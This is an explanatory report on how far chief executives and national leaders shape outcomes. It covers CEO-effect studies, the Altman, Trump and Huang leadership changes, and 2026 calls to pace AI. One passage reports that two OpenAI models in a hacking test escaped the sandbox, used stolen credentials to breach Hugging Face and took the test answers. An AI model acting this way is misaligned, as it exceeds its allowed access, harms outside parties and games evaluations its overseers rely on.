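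The method is called variance decomposition. Researchers take a measure such as return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) for many companies and years. They attribute as much of the variation as they can to the calendar year, then do the same with what remains for the industry, each company's own average, and finally the chief executive. In the data analysed in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), chief executives accounted for 18 percent of the variation when they came last and 53 percent when they came first. If a company does well for years under one chief executive, the figures alone can't show whether the company or the chief executive deserves the credit.

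Part of the dispute about Lieberson and O'Connor is over which denominator to use. The same leader effect that is 18 percent of the total variance is 29 percent of the variance left after accounting for year, industry and company.

### How luck can look like leadership

Suppose a yearly coin toss sets a company's return on assets at 8 percent for heads and 4 percent for tails. Two chief executives run the company for four years each, and neither influences the result. The first gets three heads and a tail and averages 7 percent, while the second gets three tails and a head and averages 5 percent.

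Every yearly return is 2 points away from the company's overall average of 6 percent, so the squared differences add up to 8 × 4 = 32. Each chief's average is 1 point away from 6 percent, so the squared differences for the chiefs add up to 8 × 1 = 8 over the same eight years. The method therefore attributes 8/32, or 25 percent, of the variation to the chiefs. Other tosses would give other figures, but the average across many such companies is one seventh, or about 14 percent. If each chief served for ten years, the average would be about 5 percent.

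Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, ran a similar test on data from the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012. Carrier Management (2015) reports that their chief executives served four years on average. In the real data, the chief executives accounted for 17.7 percent of the variation in return on assets. When Fitza replaced every company's results with random numbers, they still accounted for 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 4 to 5 percent of the variation was clearly more than chance.

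Quigley and Graffin repeated the analysis without chief executives who had served only one year. They also tried a multilevel model, which is designed for data in which years are grouped by chief executive, chief executives by company, and companies by industry.

| Share of variation in return on assets | Real data, standard method | Random data, standard method | Real data, multilevel model | Random data, multilevel model |
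|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 9.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Company | 25.8% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Chief executive | 18.0% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 44.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 99.7% |

The chiefs' 11 percent share in random data comes from the makeup of the sample. It had 2,228 more chiefs than companies, which is 11 percent of its 20,348 yearly results. A standard correction for the number of variables removes this share entirely in the random data and lowers the chiefs' share in the real data from 18 to 13 percent. Fitza subtracted too much because his random numbers varied as widely as the real results, as if every difference between companies were luck.

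This answers the objection about luck that changes every year, but luck can also last. Suppose one coin toss, representing a hit product or a long lawsuit, decides four years of returns, and each toss happens to coincide with a new chief's arrival. In half of the companies with two such chiefs, the chiefs will have different average returns, and the analysis will credit them with all the variation. Neither the correction nor the multilevel model can distinguish this luck from real leadership, which would produce the same figures. Fitza's reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), found that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method.

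Quigley and Graffin accept that they did not rule out luck that coincides with a chief executive's term, such as the recall of faulty ignition switches that Mary Barra inherited when she took over General Motors. They expect such luck to cancel out over many chief executives, because it hides some real differences and exaggerates others. It does cancel out in the average, but it still increases the variation. If half of chief executives add 2 points to profits and half subtract 2, the average squared difference from the mean is 4. If luck then adds or subtracts 1 point at random, the results become +3, +1, −1 and −3, and the average squared difference rises to 5. The multilevel figure of 22 percent is therefore probably too high for the companies in the sample, though nobody knows by how much.

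### Managers who moved between companies

If the same person makes similar choices at two companies, luck at one of them is a less likely explanation. Bertrand and Schoar (*Managing with Style*, 2003) followed about 500 top managers across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. For each type of decision, they adjusted for the company's usual level, the year and changes in the company's finances, then measured how much more of the variation they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

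| Decision or result | Variation explained without managers | With managers | Carried over to the next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Research and development | 78% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% | 0.31 |

The last column shows how much a manager's habits carried over from one company to the next. If a manager's first company spent one point more on research than expected, the second tended to spend 0.65 points more. For capital spending, the figure was only 0.05. Capital spending, which includes buying chips and building data centres, is the decision in the table that most closely matches the speed of scaling, and it is the one on which managers' habits carried over least.

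Bertrand and Schoar also repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than they did. The link almost disappeared, falling to 0.09 for research, so the changes came after the manager arrived. But companies do not choose managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured cause and effect. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expansion and wait until they arrive to begin.

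In 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who had left for reasons unrelated to company strategy, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures. They changed much more after other departures, which suggests that boards often replace the leader and the strategy together. This is good evidence that companies select leaders to suit a course they already want.

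Chief executives also share their influence with other managers. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other senior managers at American companies from 2004 to 2017, and found that the other managers had a smaller but still important effect on performance. A new chief executive who keeps the old team therefore replaces only part of the leadership.

### Hospital stays and sudden deaths

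Illness offers a cleaner test because boards do not choose when it happens. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company's results in years when its chief executive was in hospital with those in other years under the same person. A ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of the average. Investment and asset growth also fell.

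Short hospital stays can mean long absences from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who did not go to hospital. To check whether poor results were making chief executives ill, Bennedsen and colleagues considered only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and still found that profits fell. Profits fell about half as much when other senior managers went into hospital as when chief executives did. In an earlier paper, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that performance fell after the deaths of chief executives but not after those of board members.

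These are mostly small and medium-sized companies, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. A bigger problem is that the study measures what happens when nobody fully does the chief executive's job. It shows that companies need someone doing that job, but a different person might have made much the same choices.

In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) examined how share prices reacted when chief executives died and had to be replaced. Prices tended to rise after the deaths of old chief executives, and the reactions predicted how the company would perform afterwards. They conclude that chief executives matter but that many reduce shareholder value. Judged by shareholder value, a chief executive who gave up revenue to test a model for longer could count as a bad one.

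### National leaders who died in office

Researchers have also used deaths to test how much national leaders affect economic growth. Voters tend to remove leaders in bad times, so comparing growth before and after an election would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations because those might have been responses to economic trouble.

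For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, and asked whether the change was unusual for that country. The changes varied 31 percent more than they would have by chance. Some successors did better than their predecessors and others worse, so growth did not generally rise or fall. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent a year after his death. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

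The estimate for autocrats was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders.

There were only 57 deaths, so the smaller groups contain few cases. The test also detects no effect if successors resemble their predecessors, even if each has great influence. A democracy whose main parties choose similar candidates would give the same result as one whose leaders have no power. The result also doesn't identify good leaders. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual national leaders and found few that were statistically distinguishable from zero.

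### From one company's profit to a whole industry's direction

Profit and growth are poor proxies for the five choices that make up AI's trajectory. Two chief executives might earn the same profit, one by releasing models early and the other by selling fewer but safer ones. Leaders may well have more influence over a release date or a list of permitted customers than over profit, which also depends on customers, rivals and luck. Jones and Olken make a similar point about governments, whose leaders can change many policies without affecting an outcome as broad as national growth. So the absence of a growth effect in democracies does not show that a new American president would leave AI policy unchanged.

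There is also a gap between a company and its industry. In an invented example, four developers each spend $100 billion a year on training models, and a new chief at one of them cuts this to $60 billion. A study of that company would find an enormous leader effect of 40 percent. The effect on the industry depends on the other three:

| How rivals respond | Industry spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
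| They carry on as before | $360 billion | −10% |
| They take over chips and customers, and together spend $30 billion more | $390 billion | −2.5% |
| They all make the same cut | $240 billion | −40% |

Chips are scarce, so rivals would probably buy at least some of those the first company gave up. None of these studies measured how competitors reacted.

Variance decomposition can also miss a leader's influence on an industry. If one chief executive's decision makes every competitor speed up, all the companies' results change together, and the method attributes the change to the year or the industry. The estimated leader effect could therefore be small even in an industry that one person had transformed.

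### Founders whom the samples miss

The founders with the most secure control are largely missing from the best-known company studies. Fitza, like Quigley and Graffin, had to drop companies that had only one chief executive throughout the study period, because the data cannot separate that person's effect from the company's. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg has always run, would be dropped. Bertrand and Schoar could measure only managers who had changed employers. The American samples also excluded companies that were not publicly traded, as OpenAI still is not.

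Long-serving chiefs who do appear in these studies may get too little credit. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) criticised earlier studies for comparing chiefs with their company's average over the whole period. If a founder ran the company for most of that time, the average largely reflects the founder's own results. Their alternative method gave a high CEO effect, and FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* lists a larger study from 2022 that generally confirmed it.

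The evidence on concentrated power suggests that it makes leaders matter more. Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in family companies and in companies without boards, and significant effects in fast-growing companies and in industries with highly educated staff. Jones and Olken's result for autocrats fits this pattern. If Zuckerberg changed his mind or was replaced, Meta could therefore change more than the usual estimates imply. But unlike a small Danish family business, a frontier AI company has to raise tens of billions of dollars and keep up with rivals that release a new model every few months, and any successor would face the same pressures.

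Jones and Olken detected an effect of national leaders on economic growth by studying 57 deaths in office. Frontier AI has had only a handful of changes of leader, and boards, voters or the leaders themselves chose the timing of most of them, so nobody can yet run a comparable test on the industry.

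## What happened when leaders changed at OpenAI, Nvidia and the White House

Frontier AI has had few changes of leader, and three of them left a detailed public record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025, and Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026. Each is a rough natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that they can use to estimate the effect of changing a leader. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, so the practical approach is to compare the five choices before and after it.

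### Five days at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor. Altman sat on the board with two colleagues from the company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

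| November 2023 | Board | Staff | Microsoft and other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Four directors dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief | Brockman and three senior researchers resigned | Microsoft heard minutes before the public did |
| Saturday 18 | Began talks about Altman's return | Managers pressed the directors to resign | Investors lobbied for Altman |
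| Sunday 19 | Ended the talks and appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Many refused to meet Shear | Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory |
| Monday 20 | Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal | More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft | Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them |
| Tuesday 21 | Agreed to take Altman back | Most stayed | The share sale could go ahead |

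The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. As examples, Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't trust the information it receives, whatever its view of the pace of development.

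Shear's appointment is the best evidence that the dismissal might have changed OpenAI's course. Two months earlier he had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, it should drop to one or two. He held the job for about three days, too little time to slow development.

The directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they could no longer count on employees to work for his successor. The share sale would probably have fallen through if he left, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money. Their threat to leave for Microsoft was somewhat credible because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, ran the data centres, and had reportedly paid out only part of the roughly $13 billion it had promised. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign the letter and did not want to work at Microsoft. The threat may therefore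 have been partly a bluff, but the board could not have tested it without risking the company.

Toner reportedly told managers during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that the board had also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put two of the leading developers under Anthropic's leaders.

Altman's opponents won some concessions. He and Brockman returned as executives but not as board members, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, along with two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

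### OpenAI's choices after Altman came back

Altman ran OpenAI both before and after the crisis, so the case offers little evidence about the effect of a new chief executive. The board did change, losing three of the four directors who had voted against him.

OpenAI continued to scale. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. It also did not become more cautious about releases. The Washington Post reported that staff had to squeeze tests for the most severe risks into about a week to meet the May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. In January 2024 the company removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, but still prohibited developing weapons.

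The record on safeguards is more mixed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis, but had set up the team behind it before the dismissal. In July 2023 it had promised a fifth of the compute it then had to a group led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the group. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, said the number of staff working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August.

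The failed dismissal may have contributed to these departures, since it left the people most worried about Altman's judgement with fewer allies on the board. But competitors were releasing new models throughout this period, and OpenAI might have put more effort into products anyway. Some of those who left went on to compete with OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Murati, who left that September, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

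### The split that created Anthropic

OpenAI's best-known departures came three years before the crisis. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Several colleagues left at about the same time, including his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop powerful models safely and whether they could trust those leaders to do it. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that people with a different one should pursue it themselves.

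Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, was at first the more cautious developer. It had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's work led OpenAI to release its chatbot sooner, even though Anthropic was delaying its own release.

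Anthropic, founded by people worried about safety, also needed money to stay at the frontier. In a 2023 pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The same reasoning underlies the race models.

The split probably improved safeguards elsewhere. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Governments were also pressing all three companies at the time, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

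But a new lab also adds a competitor, which can make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, adding a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. However, all labs in the model behave alike, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from a more careful lab whose methods others copy. Anthropic's founders might also have joined another developer otherwise. Still, they could not change OpenAI's course by leaving, and within a few years they were running a company that followed much the same course with stricter rules.

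### What a new president changed

President Biden's main order on AI, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than developers were known to have used for any model at the time. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

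| Biden's policy | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs and safety tests | Revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and some model weights, issued in January 2025 | Declined to enforce them from May 2025 |
| Bans on selling the most advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022 | Kept the system, but allowed more sales from the summer of 2025 |
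| AI Safety Institute | Kept it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Federal land for data centres | Replaced this with a broader programme in July 2025 |

Revoking the order deprived the government of information but didn't remove any limit on scaling or release, because the order had never given officials the power to approve a model or slow its training. Developers could still test models with the renamed institute voluntarily. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws, and some states resisted lighter regulation. That September, California required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

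Both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Trump was less consistent about how to do this. In April 2025 his officials stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. They reversed the decision in July, shortly after Huang met Trump. The government obtained 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from sales of older chips to China (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). In December 2025 Trump also agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share.

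The new president kept the goal of winning the AI race with China but let Chinese customers buy better chips, which a different winner of the 2024 election might not have done. This could affect how fast Chinese developers scale, since a shortage of chips is their main limit.

Trump's influence is hard to separate from everything else that changed in January 2025. On the day he took office, DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind. By October 2026 his administration had itself provided for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The same president had revoked Biden's order, so something other than a change of leader must have caused the shift in policy. The most likely causes are more capable models and a series of security incidents.

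### Nvidia without Huang

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had always run it, so studies like Fitza's would exclude it, as they would Meta. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports his resignation. He reportedly left for reasons unrelated to AI strategy, which would make his departure initially the cleanest of the three experiments.

Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November 2026. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. Jones said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue "without interruption".

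Investors were less calm, as the share price shows.

| Period in 2026 | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|
| Early trading on 12 November | Down 13% |
| Five trading days to 13 November | Down 12.75%, while the main American indexes rose |
| End of October to 20 November | Down more than 29% |
| 23 November, around midday | Up about 34% in a day |
| 24 November | Gave back some of the gain |

AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reports a 13 percent fall, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reports 12.75 percent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the 29 percent fall, which began before anyone knew that Huang would leave. The shares had already fallen from an October record amid wider doubts about the value of AI companies, according to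 EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit* (2026).

The figures for the week of the resignation are a better guide to the market's view of the scandal, because other shares were rising. But they reflect both the loss of Huang and the fear that investigators would find illegal exports. Customers had the same fear. Before the resignation, Martin's sources in the trade knew of a few uneasy buyers and at least one that had put off a purchase to wait for the investigation's findings.

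On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. The quarter ended before Huang left, so these results do not show how the company performed without him. Its forecasts are more informative. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that management raised expected growth for the next financial year from 70 to 75 percent. The company had already planned its chips through 2028 and had supply agreements running to the end of the decade. Kress told investors that "our ambition will not change" and described the past month as "business as usual", though she acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees.

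Kress was more cautious than Huang about financial guarantees, under which Nvidia promises to pay if a customer cannot meet its obligations. These guarantees help newer cloud companies borrow money for data centres, so a chief executive who gave fewer of them could slow scaling across the industry without changing Nvidia's chips. Her caution is the only visible sign that she might have run Nvidia differently, and her 11 days in the job were too few to show whether it would become policy.

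### How Nvidia's board reversed itself

Hours before the results on 17 November, Huang said publicly that he was willing to return. Jones replied on the earnings call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, 2026) reports that Jones told employees the next day that the directors had acted because of Huang's personal conduct and a lack of candour. Nvidia announced that the same directors voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang and said they were now satisfied with his candour.

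Huang could not have forced this result with his own votes, because he owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia and the company has no special founders' shares. Its board was therefore legally freer to refuse him than Meta's would be to refuse Zuckerberg. The pressure came from an open letter asking for his return, which had more than 150,000 signatures by 15 November. Its organisers said that over 7,500 were from current Nvidia employees, but Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that nobody could verify the names. Nvidia's employees did not publicly threaten to resign en masse, as OpenAI's had.

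The decisive push seems to have come from the White House. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reports by The New York Times and the Financial Times. Huang's allies, including Uber founder Travis Kalanick, began lobbying within hours of the resignation. After returning from China, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang. Vance then worked to assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he did not face criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and the head of intelligence. Nobody brought Kress into the talks.

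Trump also told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump dialled into a board meeting. Trump said the fall in Nvidia's shares had made the directors easier to persuade. Nvidia's announcement confirms that the board relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government", but does not name the officials or give the basis for their assurances.

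Trump had several reasons to intervene. Madhani and Rugaber report that he feared further falls in the stock market and worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. He also considered Huang's talent unique. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that Trump held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside advisers manage them without his direction. In *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (The Business Times, 2026), an unnamed source says Trump believed working closely with Huang was the best way to protect national security.

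Only the government could give the assurance the directors wanted, so they depended on it much as a company that needs an export licence does. They could still have waited for the committee of independent directors to finish investigating Huang, but they reinstated him before it had. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes several governance specialists who condemned the reversal, including Daniel Kinderman, who called it "the mark of crony capitalism". Four of the ten directors had sat on the board since the 1990s, which may have made them less independent of Huang, although they had also accepted his resignation.

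The lawyer Ann Lipton, quoted in *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (The Business Times, 2026), sees the intervention as part of the administration's habit of interfering in management decisions. The government had already taken stakes in other companies. *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) includes Intel and U.S. Steel among the companies it has intervened in.

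Nvidia's governance did change. Jones remains chair, a new committee of independent directors oversees trade compliance and national security, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes could affect who gets its chips, especially in Asia, but they resulted from the scandal and would probably have happened under Kress too. By early December 2026, Nvidia had announced no change to its chip roadmap as a result of Huang's departure or return.

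### Whether the reinstatements show that leaders matter

Many people went to great trouble to get two of the leaders back, which suggests that leaders make a difference. Nvidia's shares rose by about a third in a day, after executives had spent the previous week promising that nothing would change without Huang. Investors evidently did not believe that promise, or did not think it covered everything they valued in him.

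Investors' reaction is strong evidence that they thought Huang mattered, but weaker evidence that he did. The jump on 23 November also reflected the news that the government did not consider him a security threat, and perhaps a belief that the government would protect Nvidia from further trouble. Part of the jump may also have been a recovery from panic. The shares rose 34 percent after falling 29 percent, which left them about 5 percent below their price at the end of October.

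A leader can also be very valuable without changing a company's direction. Kerravala thinks Nvidia showed that it could carry out its plans without its founder, but not who would decide what came after them. Investors may have wanted Huang because they trusted him to stay on the present course and choose the next chips well. They also cared about his influence on other companies. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some feared Nvidia's investments and its support for the wider AI industry could weaken or collapse if he left. If they were right, one person made the whole industry scale considerably faster.

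Pfeffer and Salancik's account of selection fits both reinstatements well. Groups with power over a company defended the chief executive who suited them, and the directors gave way. The public pressure did not concern safeguards or a slower pace in either case. But selection matters only if the candidates would act differently. OpenAI's employees and investors would have had little reason to fight for Altman's return if they had expected a successor to run the company just as he did. Their resistance suggests they believed a leader could change the company, at least for the worse.

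The effect on the industry could still have been small. If the board had kept Shear and he had slowed OpenAI down, hundreds of its researchers might have gone to Microsoft, which had the chips, money and rights to continue their work. The move would have delayed the work by months, and some people would have gone elsewhere, but most of the work would have continued at a company whose shareholders could demand a profit from it. Anthropic's founding is a precedent, since people who rejected OpenAI's direction left and started another AI developer.

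Trump's part in Huang's return suggests that structures don't explain everything. The government had no formal vote at Nvidia, and no law required a president to call its directors. Another president with the same powers might have left the decision to the board, in which case Kress or an outsider would now be running the company. Trump changed who led Nvidia, though there is no sign yet that this changed what the company makes.

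### How little three cases can prove

Altman was out for four days and Huang for 11. Nvidia's chips take years to design, and frontier developers contract for compute years in advance, so no successor could have changed the speed of scaling in that time. A successor could have delayed a release or refused a customer, but neither company is publicly known to have faced such a decision while its founder was away. The lack of change during these absences therefore doesn't show how much leaders matter.

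The change of president has lasted longer, but there is no way to observe what would have happened if Biden's policies had continued with the same Chinese models and chip shortages. Developers' spending grew enormously after January 2025, but it was already growing quickly.

Even three clean cases would reveal little about how often new leaders change an organisation's course. If they did so half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of three new leaders would. If they did so a third of the time, that chance would be about 30 percent. These three cases are also not independent, since Trump appears in two of them and the Nvidia directors knew what had happened at OpenAI. All three are famous because the change was sudden or bitterly disputed. A chief executive who leaves quietly and hands over to a chosen deputy attracts much less attention, and may have more or less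 influence on what follows.

A more informative case would be a successor who wanted a different course and stayed for two or three years with the board's support. No leading American developer of frontier AI has had one yet. The closest case is Anthropic, whose founders had to start their own company to get that much control.

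## AI leaders who asked to slow down in 2026

In 2026 several leaders of frontier AI developers said the industry was moving too fast. They called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, usually by agreement among developers or states. If leaders steer their companies, at least some of the five choices should have changed afterwards.

| 2026 | Calls for a slower pace | What developers and officials did |
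|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic asks for a coordinated way to pause | Anthropic switches off two models because of an export order |
| July and August | More than 1,200 employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI discloses a break-in by its agents and pauses some training |
| September | Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei publish essays; Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agree with Amodei | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; the Treasury secretary rules out a pause |
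| October and November | Amodei proposes a law that includes speed limits | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers; Anthropic releases a stronger model and lists its shares |

### From Anthropic's June call to a petition

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors (recursive self-improvement) without meaningful human oversight.

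An accident at OpenAI made the subject more urgent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. The models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other security flaws to break into its systems and take the answers.

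Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI's training may have encouraged such behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in some training runs, models had received rewards after getting around missing or broken tools in unintended ways.

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They appealed to governments because, they wrote, every company and country faces intense competitive pressure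 not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from that day, has 1,134 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Fist and Khan note that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement from their official accounts.

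The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The Decoder reports that the signatories disagree among themselves. The think tank IFP calls "pacing" a vague term, and under the definition it proposes, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. A chief executive could therefore sign the statement and keep scaling at full speed without breaking any promise.

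### What OpenAI paused and what it cost

OpenAI went further than the petition asked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons. One was the break-in. The other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI took three steps:

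- Right after the break-in, it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted version fairly quickly.
- It stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. That run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many research jobs involving Astra.

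OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for lost time or money. Other evidence suggests that the losses were moderate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. That count gives large and small experiments equal weight, and OpenAI was using smaller ones to check its safeguards, so research could have slowed even as the count rose. But research clearly did not stop, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

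Two weeks is a short time even at the present pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, the longest tasks models could complete would have been about 8 percent shorter. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the effect was probably smaller.

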